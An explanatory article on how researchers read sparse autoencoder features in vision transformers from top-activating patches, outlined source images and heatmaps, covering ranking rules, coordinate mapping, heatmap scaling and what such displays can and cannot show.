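# Reading sparse features in vision transformers from example patches, outlined images and activation heatmaps

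## Vision transformers, sparse features and the pictures used to read them

A vision transformer is a neural network that cuts an image into square patches and processes them as a sequence. The network turns each patch into a long list of numbers that people can't read directly. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, simpler network that researchers train to rewrite each list as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. They call these entries features, and hope each one stands for something a person could name, such as gravel, a dog's nose or a sharp corner.

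The features in the dictionary have no labels. To find out what a feature responds to, researchers look at the patches on which it fires most strongly, the full photographs those patches came from, and heatmaps showing where it fires in each photograph. These pictures take only seconds to read, but it is less obvious how much a reader can conclude from them, because that depends on how the activation values are computed.

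### Patches, tokens and attention

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) gave the vision transformer its standard form. The model cuts an image of height $H$ and width $W$ into square patches $P$ pixels on a side, which gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches. A 224-pixel square image with 16-pixel patches has 196 of them, in a 14 by 14 grid.

Each patch has 16 × 16 pixels in three colours, or 768 numbers. The network multiplies these numbers by a learned matrix to get a vector of fixed length (also 768 in the Base model). It then adds a learned vector for the patch's position, which would otherwise not be recorded. The result is a patch token. The network keeps one vector per position through all its layers (12 in Base) and changes it at every layer, so "patch token" always means the vector at one position at a particular layer.

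The sequence also includes one CLS token (short for "classification"), which does not correspond to any patch. It starts from a learned vector and gathers information about the whole image. In the original design, the classifier at the end of the network takes only this token as input.

Every layer then does two things. A small network processes each token on its own, and a step called attention moves information between tokens. For attention, the layer computes three vectors from each token: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. It compares each token's query with the keys of all the tokens and turns the comparisons into positive weights that sum to one:

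$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(qk^\top/\sqrt{D_h}\right), \qquad \text{output} = Av$$

Here $D_h$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. Each token receives a weighted average of all the tokens' values. Several of these operations, called heads, run in parallel, and the layer adds their combined output to the vector the token already had. This running total is called the residual stream, and SAEs for vision transformers often take their inputs from it.

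That formula gives no preference to neighbouring patches, so the top left corner of an image can influence the bottom right corner in the first layer of a vision transformer. In older convolutional networks, a unit in an early layer receives input from only a small window of the image. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how far across the image each head gathers information. They found that some heads in the lowest layers already attend to most of the image, while others attend mostly to nearby patches. The average distance increases with depth.

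So the vector at row 5, column 9 of a middle layer is not simply a description of the 16-pixel square at row 5, column 9. It began as one and has since taken in material from anywhere in the picture. (A few patch tokens, called high-norm tokens, grow unusually large vectors, and *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) describes SAEs trained on such tokens alone.)

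### Why single neurons are hard to read

The obvious way to look inside a network is one neuron at a time, which sometimes works well but often doesn't. A neuron is a single entry in one of the network's vectors, and some neurons, called polysemantic, respond to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes one in InceptionV1, a convolutional image classifier, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images optimised to excite this neuron contained whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a common element.

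Olah and colleagues also observed polysemantic neurons forming in a network. One layer of InceptionV1 has a clean car detector, which responds to windows above and wheels below. In the next layer, the car signal is spread over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. They named this phenomenon superposition and explained it partly by geometry. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but for exponentially many that are almost perpendicular. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, later layers can separate the two signals, so the network can represent both with fewer neurons.

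*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, states the superposition hypothesis as $m \gg d$, where $m$ is the number of features a model encodes and $d$ is the number of dimensions it encodes them in. The rarer a feature is, the less often it collides with others in the same space. This fits an observation in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a study of small artificial networks, that polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1 become more common in later layers, where features such as floppy ears occur less often than the simple edge patterns of early layers. Vision transformers seem worse in this respect than convolutional networks, according to *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025).

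If superposition is the right account, the meaningful units are directions in the space of vectors, and most of them do not line up with any neuron, so researchers need a way to find them.

### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE is one such way. In the version that Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, train on patch tokens, a vector $x$ of length $d$ goes through an encoder and then a decoder:

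$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\right)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has $n$ rows, one per feature, and $n$ is much larger than $d$. Each row gives a score for how well $x$ matches one learned pattern. ReLU replaces every negative score with zero. The decoder approximates the original vector from the remaining scores. The two $b$ terms are learned offsets.

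Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on activity:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1$$

The first term rewards accuracy, and the second, the sum of all the activations, penalizes active features. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to accuracy. A common alternative, called TopK, drops the penalty and instead keeps the $k$ largest scores for each token and sets the rest to zero. With TopK the researcher fixes the maximum number of active features per token in advance, whereas under the penalty the number varies from token to token. The residual replacement study uses TopK, as does *SPG* (2026), which applies SAEs to detecting anomalies in images.

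The dictionaries are large. Stevens and colleagues use 24,576 features for CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions. CLIP's vectors have 768 dimensions, so the SAE has 32 features per dimension.

Two definitions follow from the decoder, which is easier to read as a sum:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The number $f_i(x)$ is the activation of feature $i$ on that token. Zero means the feature did not fire there. The vector $d_i$, column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$, is the feature's decoder direction. When the feature fires, it adds $d_i$, scaled by $f_i(x)$, to the reconstruction.

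The usual pictures of a feature are made from its activations alone and don't show its decoder direction. *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) shows pairs of features that fire on nearly the same images and regions but represent different properties, such as whether a pattern is present and how dense it is.

For each image, the vision transformer produces 196 patch tokens and the SAE encodes each of them, so any one feature has 196 activations. Arranged by position, they form a 14 by 14 table of numbers, mostly zeros. The training set of ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, has about 1.3 million images, which gives a single feature about 250 million activations. That is too many to read, so people look at a small selection, turned back into pictures.

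### Three pictures of one feature

*D-Scope* (2026) applies SAEs to image generators. It treats the patches with the largest activations, and the activations themselves, as the visual evidence for a feature. A full feature display has three parts.

The exemplar patch is the small square of image that corresponds to a large entry in the table, and it shows what is at that spot. Vision researchers have often shown only the whole image on which a feature fires most. The residual replacement study found this inadequate for early layers, where a feature may fire on a single patch. For example, one first-layer feature for L-shaped corners fires when the corner sits inside one patch but not when the same corner straddles several, which would be hard to guess from the whole image.

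The outlined source image is the photograph the patch came from, with a box or contour around the patch, so the reader can see what surrounds it. For example, a deeper feature from the same study fires on the foreheads of various animals. A 16-pixel square cut from a forehead may show nothing but fur, so a reader who saw only the squares would probably label the feature "fur".

The activation heatmap is the table of activations, coloured and laid over the photograph. It shows where else in the image the feature fires and where it does not. Some features in the study respond to position, firing on a particular row or column of the grid whatever the picture contains. Their exemplar patches would look like a random assortment, but heatmaps from several images would show the same stripe.

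The example patches, outlined images and heatmaps are all made from the same activation values, though choosing the examples and scaling the colours require further decisions. When the three agree, they therefore don't provide independent evidence.

### Where the pictures came from

The method is older than both SAEs and vision transformers. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) found the nine strongest activations of each feature map in a convolutional network across the ImageNet validation images and showed the corresponding image patches. Beside each patch they placed a second picture, made by running the activation backwards through the network to recover the structure that had produced it. For one feature in the top convolutional layer, the nine patches seemed to have little in common, but the second pictures showed that the feature responded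 to the grass in the background rather than the objects in front.

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) scored activation maps by how well they matched labelled image regions. For each unit of a convolutional network, they found the threshold that its activations exceed at only 0.5% of positions in the dataset. They enlarged the coarse map to the size of the image, kept the region above the threshold, and compared it with regions labelled "lamp", "striped" or "red", for example. The score was intersection over union, which is the area the two regions share divided by the area they cover together, with both areas summed over the dataset. They counted a unit as a detector for a concept if it scored above 0.04, a low cutoff.

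Human raters also looked at 15 images per unit, with the most active regions highlighted, and judged whether a phrase described most of them. For units in the deepest convolutional layer that already had an accepted human-written label, raters approved 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human-written ones. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%.

In *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) applied the paired display to transformer neurons, putting each neuron's most activating ImageNet images next to maps of its activation at every patch. In one example, the top image shows a lizard on a pebbly road, and the map is bright on the gravel and dark on the lizard. Attention allows every patch to affect every other, so they were reasonably surprised that the maps stayed local even in fairly deep layers.

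The exception was the last layer, where a neuron that responded to shopping carts was active almost uniformly across the image. To see how far the tokens had mixed by then, Ghiasi and colleagues took the classifier trained on the CLS token and applied it, unchanged, to individual patch tokens. It still classified 75.75% of images correctly on average, compared with 84.20% when applied to the CLS token. By that stage, all the tokens hold roughly the same information, so a heatmap of the patch tokens shows little about location.

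The first SAEs on CLIP followed in 2024. Gu and colleagues recount that early work applied SAEs to whole-image embeddings, and only more recent work moved to patch tokens. An SAE on whole-image embeddings gives one number per feature per image, so it can rank photographs but cannot produce a heatmap, which is why the three-part display needs patch tokens.

### Four conclusions a reader may draw

Suppose an SAE feature had a display like the gravel neuron's, with a grid of pebbly patches, outlines on stony roads, and heatmaps that cover the stones but not the lizard. Calling it "the gravel feature" can mean at least four things, and the display supports some of them better than others.

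It can mean that the feature fires on these inputs. This much is simply a record of what the SAE computed.

The label "gravel" can mean that a feature fires on all gravel and on nothing else. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, use a toy example to show why the images that activate a feature most strongly cannot establish that. A neuron is tested on six images, of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and fires on the first three. The right label is "pet", but those three images also all show animals, so a reader who sees only them has no grounds for preferring "pet" to "animal". In the paper's terms, both labels have perfect recall, the share of firings that the label covers. They differ only in precision, the share of labelled images on which the neuron fires, which is 1 for "pet" and 0.5 for "animal". Measuring precision requires looking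 at images on which the neuron did not fire.

A heatmap that is bright over pebbles can mean that the pebbles cause the feature to fire, but it only shows where the activation occurred. After several layers of attention, the cause may lie elsewhere in the image. Even when the cause is at that location, gravel is grey, rough and usually underfoot, and the picture does not show which of these properties matters. Zeiler and Fergus tested for cause directly by sliding a grey square across the image and recording the feature's activity at each position. The activity dropped sharply when the square covered the structure their visualisation had picked out. Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that certain neurons detect curves, and strong examples from a dataset are only one of them. Another uses synthetic images in which they varied the curve's angle and curvature.

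Finally, it can mean that the model uses the feature to represent gravel when it works out its answer. An activation map can't show this directly, because it concerns what happens downstream of the feature. Oikarinen and colleagues treat it as a separate function, from activation to output instead of from input to activation, and think a good explanation should cover both, perhaps in different words. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) makes the same distinction between a concept that a neuron encodes and one that the model uses. The study tested explanations that GPT-4 had written for neurons in an older language model, using only those GPT-4 had rated best. As predictions of when the neurons fire, they had a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50. When the researchers intervened on the neurons, they found no evidence that the neurons played the causal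 role the explanations implied.

Zeiler and Fergus had found the same gap in images a decade earlier. In one photograph of a car, the strongest feature in the top convolutional layer responded to the lettering on the bodywork, but the classifier's answer depended most on the wheel.

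## How a feature display is built

Making a feature display takes a trained SAE, a set of images and a fair amount of bookkeeping, most of it routine. But a few of the choices change the pictures enough that a reader could label the same feature differently.

Stevens and colleagues released their code as a Python package named saev. *Module saev*, the package's documentation, breaks the work into six steps. The software handles the first three, which are recording the vision transformer's activations, training the SAE and making the pictures. The user then proposes what the features respond to, builds datasets to test the proposals, and accepts or rejects them.

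### Choosing the images

A display can show only what the image set contains, so a narrow set can make a wrong label seem correct. Stevens and colleagues looked for features that respond to particular countries. In DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on images without captions, they found a feature that fired on their pictures of Brazil. But the ImageNet images that activated it most strongly were of lamps, so they concluded that it did not reliably detect anything Brazilian.

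In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE called PatchSAE on CLIP and looked up the same feature in several datasets. One feature responds to hockey and skating. Among photographs of flowers and pets, its top images had no clear connection with hockey or skating, and its average activation was low. Among photographs of food, its top images included one with a hockey game in the background and one of a game character on roller skates.

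Any feature that fires on at least nine images in a dataset has a top nine, so a grid of weak, unrelated matches looks as orderly as a grid of strong ones. Printing the activation under each image is an easy way to distinguish weak matches from strong ones.

By default, saev uses the ImageNet training set. *CLIP-Scope?*, a post announcing eight SAEs for different layers of a vision transformer, shows top images from LAION, a large set of captioned pictures from the web. *D-Scope* uses images generated by the diffusion transformers it studies.

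### Finding the strongest patches

The next step is to run every image through the vision transformer and save the token vectors at one layer. For 1.2 million images with 197 tokens each, these vectors take up 723 GB, according to the saev documentation.

Encoding all those tokens with a 24,576-feature SAE would give nearly six trillion activations, far too many to store. So saev works in batches and keeps a list, for each feature, of the 128 largest activations so far and the patches they came from. After each batch, it merges the largest new activations into that list and keeps the top 128. This finds the overall top 128, because any patch among them must also be in the top 128 of its own batch.

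In pseudocode, with $K$ as the length of the list:

```
for each image in the image set:
    x = resize_and_crop(image)
    tokens = vit(x) at the chosen layer, without the CLS token
    f = sae_encode(tokens)          # 196 rows, one column per feature
    for each feature i:
        add (f[p, i], image, p) to best[i] for every patch p with f[p, i] > 0
        keep the K largest entries of best[i]

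for each feature i on display:
    u = largest activation in best[i]
    for each (a, image, p) in best[i], strongest first:
        skip the image if it has already appeared
        cut out patch p
        outline patch p on the image
        colour all 196 patches of the image by f[:, i] / u
```

The last line needs the feature's activations on the whole image, including patches that did not make the list, so saev saves all 196 values for each entry. With 24,576 features and 128 entries per feature, that is about 617 million numbers.

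The software displays only some features. OSU NLP Group's *Package saev*, a later version of the guide, warns that some features never fire, some fire densely, and some fire on only two images. It recommends features that fire strongly and fairly rarely. Under the defaults in the earlier documentation, a feature qualifies if it fires on between one in a million and one in a hundred tokens and has an average activation between 0.1 and 10. The software then saves pictures for at most 400 features, which is under 2% of a 24,576-feature dictionary. A reader who finds most of these pictures easy to interpret has therefore learned little about the rest of the dictionary.

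### Ranking rules

The pseudocode ranks images by their strongest patch. Ranking them by a single score for the whole image can produce quite a different grid.

Suppose a feature fires on two images. In image A, its activation is 8 on one patch and 0 on the other 195. In image B, its activation is 2 on 40 patches and 0 on the rest.

| Ranking rule | Where it appears | Image A | Image B | Ranked first |
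|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest patch | saev (default) | 8 | 2 | A |
| Strongest patch, one per image | *D-Scope* | 8 | 2 | A |
| Mean over patches | Lim and colleagues | 0.04 | 0.41 | B |
| Sum over patches | saev (option) | 8 | 80 | B |
| Number of patches above 0.2 | Lim and colleagues | 1 | 40 | B |

Choosing the sum in saev ranks images in the same order as the mean would, because every image has 196 patches.

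The table lists Lim and colleagues twice because their paper describes the ranking in two ways. The method diagram uses the mean, while the text uses an image-level activation, defined as the number of patches with activations above 0.2. Image B ranks first under both definitions, but they can rank other images differently. An image with 10 patches at 9 has a mean of 0.46, which is higher than image B's, but only a quarter as many patches above the threshold.

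saev's default and *D-Scope*'s rule are closer than they look. A list of the strongest patches can include the same photograph many times, so saev keeps the 128 strongest patches and then shows each photograph once. *D-Scope* takes only the strongest patch from each image and keeps the 64 strongest of those. Both procedures put images in order of their strongest patch, and they differ in how many images survive. If each of a feature's top images has 40 strongly active patches, four images are enough to fill all 128 places in saev's list. *D-Scope* always ends up with 64 different images, but it has to leave out any feature that fires on fewer than 64, and these may be exactly the rare, specific features a researcher would like to see.

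saev can also rank images by the feature's activation on the CLS token, which leaves nothing to highlight.

Ranking images by strongest patch or by mean can lead a reader to different labels. For the gravel feature, the top image by strongest patch might be a lizard with one very clear patch of gravel at its feet. Ranking by mean would fill the grid with roads and beaches, and a reader might prefer the label "stony ground" or "outdoor scene". The effect could be worse for the first-layer feature that fires on L-shaped corners. The mean favours images with many corners, such as tiled walls, so "tiles" would be a natural but wrong label.

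For an SAE that works on patch tokens, ranking images by their strongest patch activation seems a better default than ranking them by their mean activation. The SAE computes each activation from a single token, whereas the mean also depends on how much of the image the feature covers. The mean is more useful when the feature responds to a style or a type of scene, where coverage matters. A display could easily include a few images chosen by each rule. All of these rules select the highest-ranked images, though, and weaker activations can look quite different.

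### From a patch number to a box on the photograph

The list gives the location of each activation as a patch number. With 16-pixel patches in a 224-pixel square, patch $p$ (counting from 0, left to right and top to bottom) is in row $\lfloor p/14 \rfloor$ and column $p \bmod 14$. Patch 87 is in row 6, column 3, because $87 = 6 \times 14 + 3$. It covers $x$ from 48 to 64 pixels and $y$ from 96 to 112 pixels in the model's input square.

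That square is usually not the original photograph. A common recipe resizes the image until its shorter side is 256 pixels and then keeps the central 224 by 224. To draw the outline on the original, the software has to undo both operations:

$$X = s\,(x + m_x), \qquad Y = s\,(y + m_y)$$

Here $s$ is the original's shorter side divided by 256, and $m_x$ and $m_y$ are the margins the crop removed from the left and top.

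Take an original of 500 by 375 pixels. The scale is $s = 375/256 \approx 1.465$, and the resized image measures about 341 by 256. The crop removes about 58.7 pixels from the left and 16 from the top. Patch 87 therefore lies at:

- $X$ from $1.465 \times (48 + 58.7) \approx 156$ to $1.465 \times (64 + 58.7) \approx 180$
- $Y$ from $1.465 \times (96 + 16) \approx 164$ to $1.465 \times (112 + 16) \approx 188$

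It is a square with sides of about 23 pixels.

If the software ignores the crop and stretches the 14 by 14 grid over the whole photograph, patch 87 appears at $X$ from 107 to 143 and $Y$ from 161 to 188. This box is too wide and doesn't touch the correct one. The error is zero at the centre of the picture and grows to 86 pixels at the left and right edges, so a researcher who checks the code on a photograph with the subject in the middle may not notice it. The stretched heatmap also colours parts of the picture that the model never received, because the crop in this example keeps only 57% of the photograph's area.

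Using the wrong resize and crop steps causes a subtler error. Some pipelines resize the shorter side directly to 224 and crop only the longer one. With those steps, patch 87 lies at $X$ from 143 to 170, about half a patch to the left of the first answer, which can be enough to confuse a dog's nose with its cheek.

The simplest way to avoid misplaced boxes is to draw them on the cropped image instead of the original. The saev demo, a web page for exploring features, does roughly this. It resizes each example photograph to 512 pixels on the shorter side and shows the central 448 by 448, so each patch becomes a 32-pixel square. These are the same proportions as resizing to 256 pixels and cropping to 224, and the boxes are in the right place as long as the model's input went through the same crop.

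The patch number can also be off by one. The model's output has the CLS token first, so patch 87 is entry 88 in the full list of 197. Code that drops the last token instead of the first still gets 196 values, which fill the 14 by 14 grid without causing an error. Every box then sits one column too far to the right, and boxes from the last column wrap to the start of the next row.

The grid depends on the model. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* covers a version of DINOv2 with 14-pixel patches. A 224-pixel input gives a 16 by 16 grid, where patch 87 is in row 5, column 7. That version also has register tokens, extra tokens that, like CLS, belong to no patch. The software has to remove these too before it lays out the grid.

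### How much of the surroundings to show

An example patch cropped exactly at its borders may be enough for a feature that responds to a colour or an edge, but it is useless for the forehead feature.

*D-Scope* centres its crop on the strongest token. A wider crop is easier to recognise, but if it covers three patches by three, the patch that fired is only a ninth of the picture, and a reader can easily name the feature after something in the other eight patches. A thin box around the central patch solves this and shows where the patch borders fall, which matters for features like the corner detector. For patches at the edge of the image, the software must either pad the crop or shift it, and after a shift the patch that fired is no longer in the middle.

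Another choice is whether to cut the crop from the original photograph or from the model's 224-pixel input. The original gives a sharper picture, but if it is large, the crop can show far more detail than the model received. In a photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels, one patch covers a square about 188 pixels on a side, which the model received as 16 pixels on a side. A reader might make out the lettering on a badge and label the feature "text" when the lettering was only a smudge in the input. A crop from the model's input looks worse but shows more accurately what the model received.

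For each feature, the residual replacement study shows the patch and the image that activate it most strongly, and the ImageNet class on which it fires most. The study found that showing the patch and the class alongside the image made features much easier to interpret. However, the class name may lead a reader to name the object when the feature responds to a texture that the object happens to have.

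An outline can be either a box around the strongest patch or a contour around every patch above some threshold. The software draws a contour by adding a line wherever a patch above the threshold borders one below it. For image A, any threshold under 8 gives the same single square. For image B, a threshold of half the image's own maximum gives a contour around all 40 patches, but a threshold of 4, half the feature's maximum over the dataset, gives no contour.

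### Colouring the heatmap

To colour a heatmap, the software turns each activation into an intensity between 0 and 1, usually by dividing by an upper value $u$ and cutting off anything above 1:

$$c_p = \min\left(1,\ \frac{f_i(x_p)}{u}\right)$$

Here $x_p$ is the token at patch $p$, and $u$ is the activation shown at full intensity. Under per-image scaling, $u$ is the largest activation in that image. Each heatmap then has at least one patch at full intensity, so a peak of 0.2 in one image looks the same as a peak of 8 in another. The reader can see where the feature fires, but not how strongly. A row of such heatmaps can make a feature look consistent when it responds strongly to one image and barely to the rest.

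Under per-feature scaling, $u$ is the feature's largest activation over the whole dataset. If that maximum is 8, the peak of 0.2 has an intensity of 2.5%, which is practically invisible and correctly shows how weak the activation is. The drawback is that one extreme patch can make all the others look faint. Image B's 40 patches, for example, have an intensity of only 25%, although they may be quite typical of the feature. Dividing by a high percentile of the feature's activations avoids this, and saev already estimates each feature's 99th percentile to detect outliers.

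Per-feature scaling is better for a display that compares images. Per-image scaling is useful for seeing the shape of a weak response, if the peak value appears next to the picture.

Heatmaps of different features are harder to compare. By default, saev gives every decoder direction a length of 1, so an activation of 8 adds more to the reconstruction than an activation of 2, even if they belong to different features. This comparison works only within one SAE, because many researchers, including Stevens and colleagues, rescale the model's vectors before training. An activation of 8 under one scaling may correspond to 0.3 under another.

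**Smoothing.** A 14 by 14 table has to be stretched to the size of the image. The plain method copies each value over its 16-pixel square and gives visible blocks. The common alternative, bilinear interpolation, treats each value as belonging to the centre of its patch and blends between neighbouring centres. If one patch has an activation of 8 and its neighbours have 0, the smoothed value at a horizontal distance $a$ and a vertical distance $b$ from the centre is:

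$$8\left(1 - \frac{a}{16}\right)\left(1 - \frac{b}{16}\right), \qquad a, b \le 16$$

Interpolation spreads the colour from one active patch over a spot of 32 by 32 pixels, four times the area of the patch, and three quarters of that spot lies over patches where the activation is exactly zero. The activations contain no information finer than the patch grid, so when a smoothed heatmap seems to follow the outline of an object, as it often does, that precision comes from the interpolation. Smoothed heatmaps look better, but showing each patch as a solid block is safer.

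**Transparency.** A heatmap needs to be visible without hiding the photograph, and these aims conflict most at the strongest patch. The saev demo covers each patch with a red square that gets brighter and more opaque as the activation increases, up to 90% opacity. At the maximum activation, the nearly solid square mostly hides the part of the photograph that activated the feature. At a quarter of the maximum, the square is so dark and transparent that it looks like a faint shadow. The demo compensates by also showing the plain photograph.

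Lim and colleagues do the opposite and use the activations as a mask. They multiply each patch of the photograph by its activation, so the active parts stay visible and the rest goes dark. This makes the strongest patch easy to see but hides its surroundings.

A heatmap can't show an activation on the CLS token, because that token doesn't correspond to any patch of the image. The sample code in OSU NLP Group's guide removes this token before passing the others to the SAE. Some SAEs, including PatchSAE, are trained on the CLS token along with the patches, so their features can activate on it. A feature's largest activation in an image may then be on the CLS token, in which case the display has to print the value beside the image.

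### What current tools show

In the saev demo, the user selects one or more patches of a photograph. The software encodes each patch with the SAE, adds up the activations and lists the five features with the largest totals, ignoring any feature that fires on more than 10% of tokens. It shows four example images for each feature, but no close-up crops. Each image appears with and without red squares, which are scaled to the largest activation stored for that feature.

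The PatchSAE demo also starts from a photograph, and the user can click on a patch. A graph shows how strongly each feature activates on the whole image and on the selected patch. The user picks one of the most active features and sees a mask over the photograph, followed by the feature's top images from ImageNet, a sketch dataset, and Caltech-101. Five activation values accompany the images from each dataset. Showing sketches beside photographs is useful because a feature that fires on both is unlikely to depend on fine texture.

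In this demo, the mask on the chosen photograph is binary. Patches above the image's lowest activation, which is usually zero, keep their full brightness, and the rest drop to about 12%. A patch with an activation of 0.01 therefore looks the same as one with an activation of 8, unlike in the graded masks that Lim and colleagues describe. The whole-image score averages over all 197 tokens, so a feature can reach the top of the list because of its activation on the CLS token, even if its mask is almost entirely dark.

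In both demos, users find features by choosing an image. This is convenient for seeing what the model picks up in a particular photograph, but it is a poor way to judge the whole dictionary because users are unlikely to see features that rarely rank among the strongest on ordinary photographs.

*D-Scope* also uses the 64 patches it displays for each feature to let users search for features by text. It embeds each patch with SigLIP 2, a model that represents images and text in the same space, and averages the embeddings, weighting each patch in proportion to its activation. A user can then type "red dress", get the feature whose average is closest to the phrase, and inspect that feature's patches.

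Prisma, an open-source toolkit, helps mostly with the earlier steps. It gives researchers a common interface to many vision transformers, so they can read out internal activations without writing new code for each model. To build a display from those activations, they still have to make the same decisions about ranking, cropping and scaling.

The plainest display, a bare grid of images, is still in use. The *CLIP-Scope?* post shows one with nine images for a single feature. Its caption gives the image set, layer and feature number, but not how the images were ranked or how strongly the feature fired on each.

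### What a caption should report

A reader needs to know the model, the layer, the image set, the ranking rule, the heatmap scaling and the firing rate. For an imaginary gravel feature, this fits into a few lines:

> This display shows feature 4071 of a 24,576-feature SAE on the residual stream of CLIP ViT-B/16 after layer 11 of 12. The nine images are those in the ImageNet training set where the feature activates most strongly on a single patch, counting only the strongest patch in each image. These activations range from 8.0 to 6.3. The heatmaps show activations divided by the feature's maximum (8.0), without smoothing. The feature fires on 0.2% of patches and 1% of images.

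Stevens and colleagues use short names such as CLIP-24K/20652, which give the model, the number of features in the SAE and the feature's index. These names are handy in running text, but they omit the layer, which affects what the features represent. Lim and colleagues trained SAEs on four layers of CLIP and looked at the top features for one patch of a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge. The features represented the bridge at layer 11 and responded to its triangular shape at layers 5 and 8. The layer 2 features were harder to interpret.

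Layer numbering conventions differ. The second-to-last layer of a 12-layer model is layer 11 in Lim and colleagues' paper, layer 10 in code that counts from zero, and layer −2 in saev's commands. Labeling it "layer 11 of 12" avoids the ambiguity.

The firing rate also needs a unit. Lim and colleagues count the share of images on which a feature fires, while saev's patch ranking works with individual patches. A feature that fires on 40 patches in each of 1% of images has a rate of 1% by image and 0.2% by patch. With either unit, the reader can use the rate to judge how small a sample the grid is. The gravel feature fires on 0.2% of the roughly 250 million patches in ImageNet, or about 500,000 times, and the display shows nine of them.

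With a labelled dataset, one more number is worth adding. Lim and colleagues compute a label entropy, which measures how widely a feature's activation spreads over the image classes:

$$H = -\sum_c q_c \log q_c$$

Here $q_c$ is class $c$'s share of the feature's total activation over its top images. $H$ is zero if all of these images belong to one class, and $\log 10 \approx 2.3$ if ten classes contribute equally. The low-entropy features that Lim and colleagues examined tended to represent something specific, such as a single class, while an interpretable feature with high entropy captured a style that its images shared. Entropy can't separate a feature for dogs from a feature for the colour blue, because dog breeds are spread over many ImageNet classes. Lim and colleagues therefore also report the standard deviation of the class numbers, which is small for the dog feature and large for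 the blue one because ImageNet numbers related classes close together.

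## The view that examples and heatmaps are enough for a working label

Most work on SAE features in vision transformers relies heavily on people looking at pictures, as *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* observes. This practice is defensible if someone who looks at the strongest patches, the photographs around them and the heatmaps can usually write a label good enough to work with, even if the pictures don't prove what the feature means. Such a label might be used to sort features into types or to choose which ones to test in an experiment.

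### The case for looking

Many visual patterns are easy to recognise but hard to name. The residual replacement study describes many features with pictures because some were difficult to describe concisely in words, although the top images or patches often made the pattern clear. Its categories also allow for this difficulty, since "semantic" includes concepts that no single word describes, and "miscellaneous" is for patches that clearly resemble one another but fit no other category.

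They preferred human readers to automatic labelling partly for the same reason. Many automatic methods use CLIP to match a feature's images with words from a fixed list. If the right description isn't on the list, or CLIP represents it poorly, the method can't produce it. A person can notice what the images have in common before finding words for it.

The argument for real photographs is that synthesised images can be hard to interpret. To synthesise an image for a feature, software starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase the feature's activation. The results look noisy, so researchers add constraints to make them look more natural, which makes it hard to tell how much of the image comes from the feature and how much from the constraints. Stevens and colleagues warn that such images can be "unrealistic or misleading". The residual replacement study left them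 out because they tend to be less interpretable in vision transformers. Real photographs don't have the artificial patterns that synthesis can produce, and they show how the feature responds to the kind of input the model normally gets.

Things in real photographs tend to occur together, so natural examples may not show which of them activates a unit. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, give the example of dog eyes, which usually appear with dog faces.

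Supporters of this view can accept that, because they treat the label as a hypothesis. In one example from Stevens and colleagues, the user selects a blue jay's wing, and the example images for the strongest feature there suggest the label "blue feathers". The user then tests the label by suppressing the feature and checking whether the model still predicts "blue jay".

Looking at examples can also rule out a hypothesis with little effort. Stevens and colleagues found a CLIP feature that fires on car accidents, plane crashes and cartoons of crashes. The closest feature they could find in DINOv2 fired on only some of these pictures, and its top ImageNet images showed that it was not a crash feature. They also checked a "Brazil" feature in CLIP against pictures that should not activate it. It fired on Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the patterned pavement of Copacabana, but not on Machu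 Picchu or the Argentine flag.

### 6,600 features, read by hand

The largest test of this approach is the annotation work in the residual replacement study, which appeared at NeurIPS 2025. The researchers trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream at every layer of three vision transformers: CLIP, DINOv2 and a supervised model trained on labelled images. Earlier studies had mostly looked at late layers. For each layer, the researchers chose an SAE that explained more than 85% of the variance in the model's vectors.

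They first asked whether SAE features are easier to read than neurons. For each layer, they drew 640 displays at random, some of features and some of neurons, and rated them without knowing which was which. They judged whether each display was interpretable, answering "yes" (1 point), "maybe" (0.5) or "no" (0), and briefly explained each answer. Because their knowledge of the field might have made them too generous, they repeated the exercise with 16 undergraduate and graduate students without specialist knowledge, who each spent about two hours on it.

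Both groups rated features clearly higher than neurons at every layer. The paper reports the average scores only in a graph, and the averages are ambiguous because a layer could score 0.5 if every rating was "maybe" or if the ratings were split evenly between "yes" and "no".

Features in early and late layers were generally easier to read than those in middle layers. Middle-layer features often took effort to work out, because they represented things like the narrow space between two objects or the vanishing point where parallel lines seem to meet. A person can eventually see such patterns, which a list of object names would miss.

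The researchers then annotated 200 features per layer in each model, about 6,600 in total, and sorted them into 11 categories. Two categories were for failures. "Polysemantic" meant the patches or images fell into several unrelated groups, and "uninterpretable" meant they had nothing visible in common. In the supervised model, many features in the early layers responded to colours and lines, and features that responded to objects became more common in deeper layers. CLIP and DINOv2 showed similar patterns.

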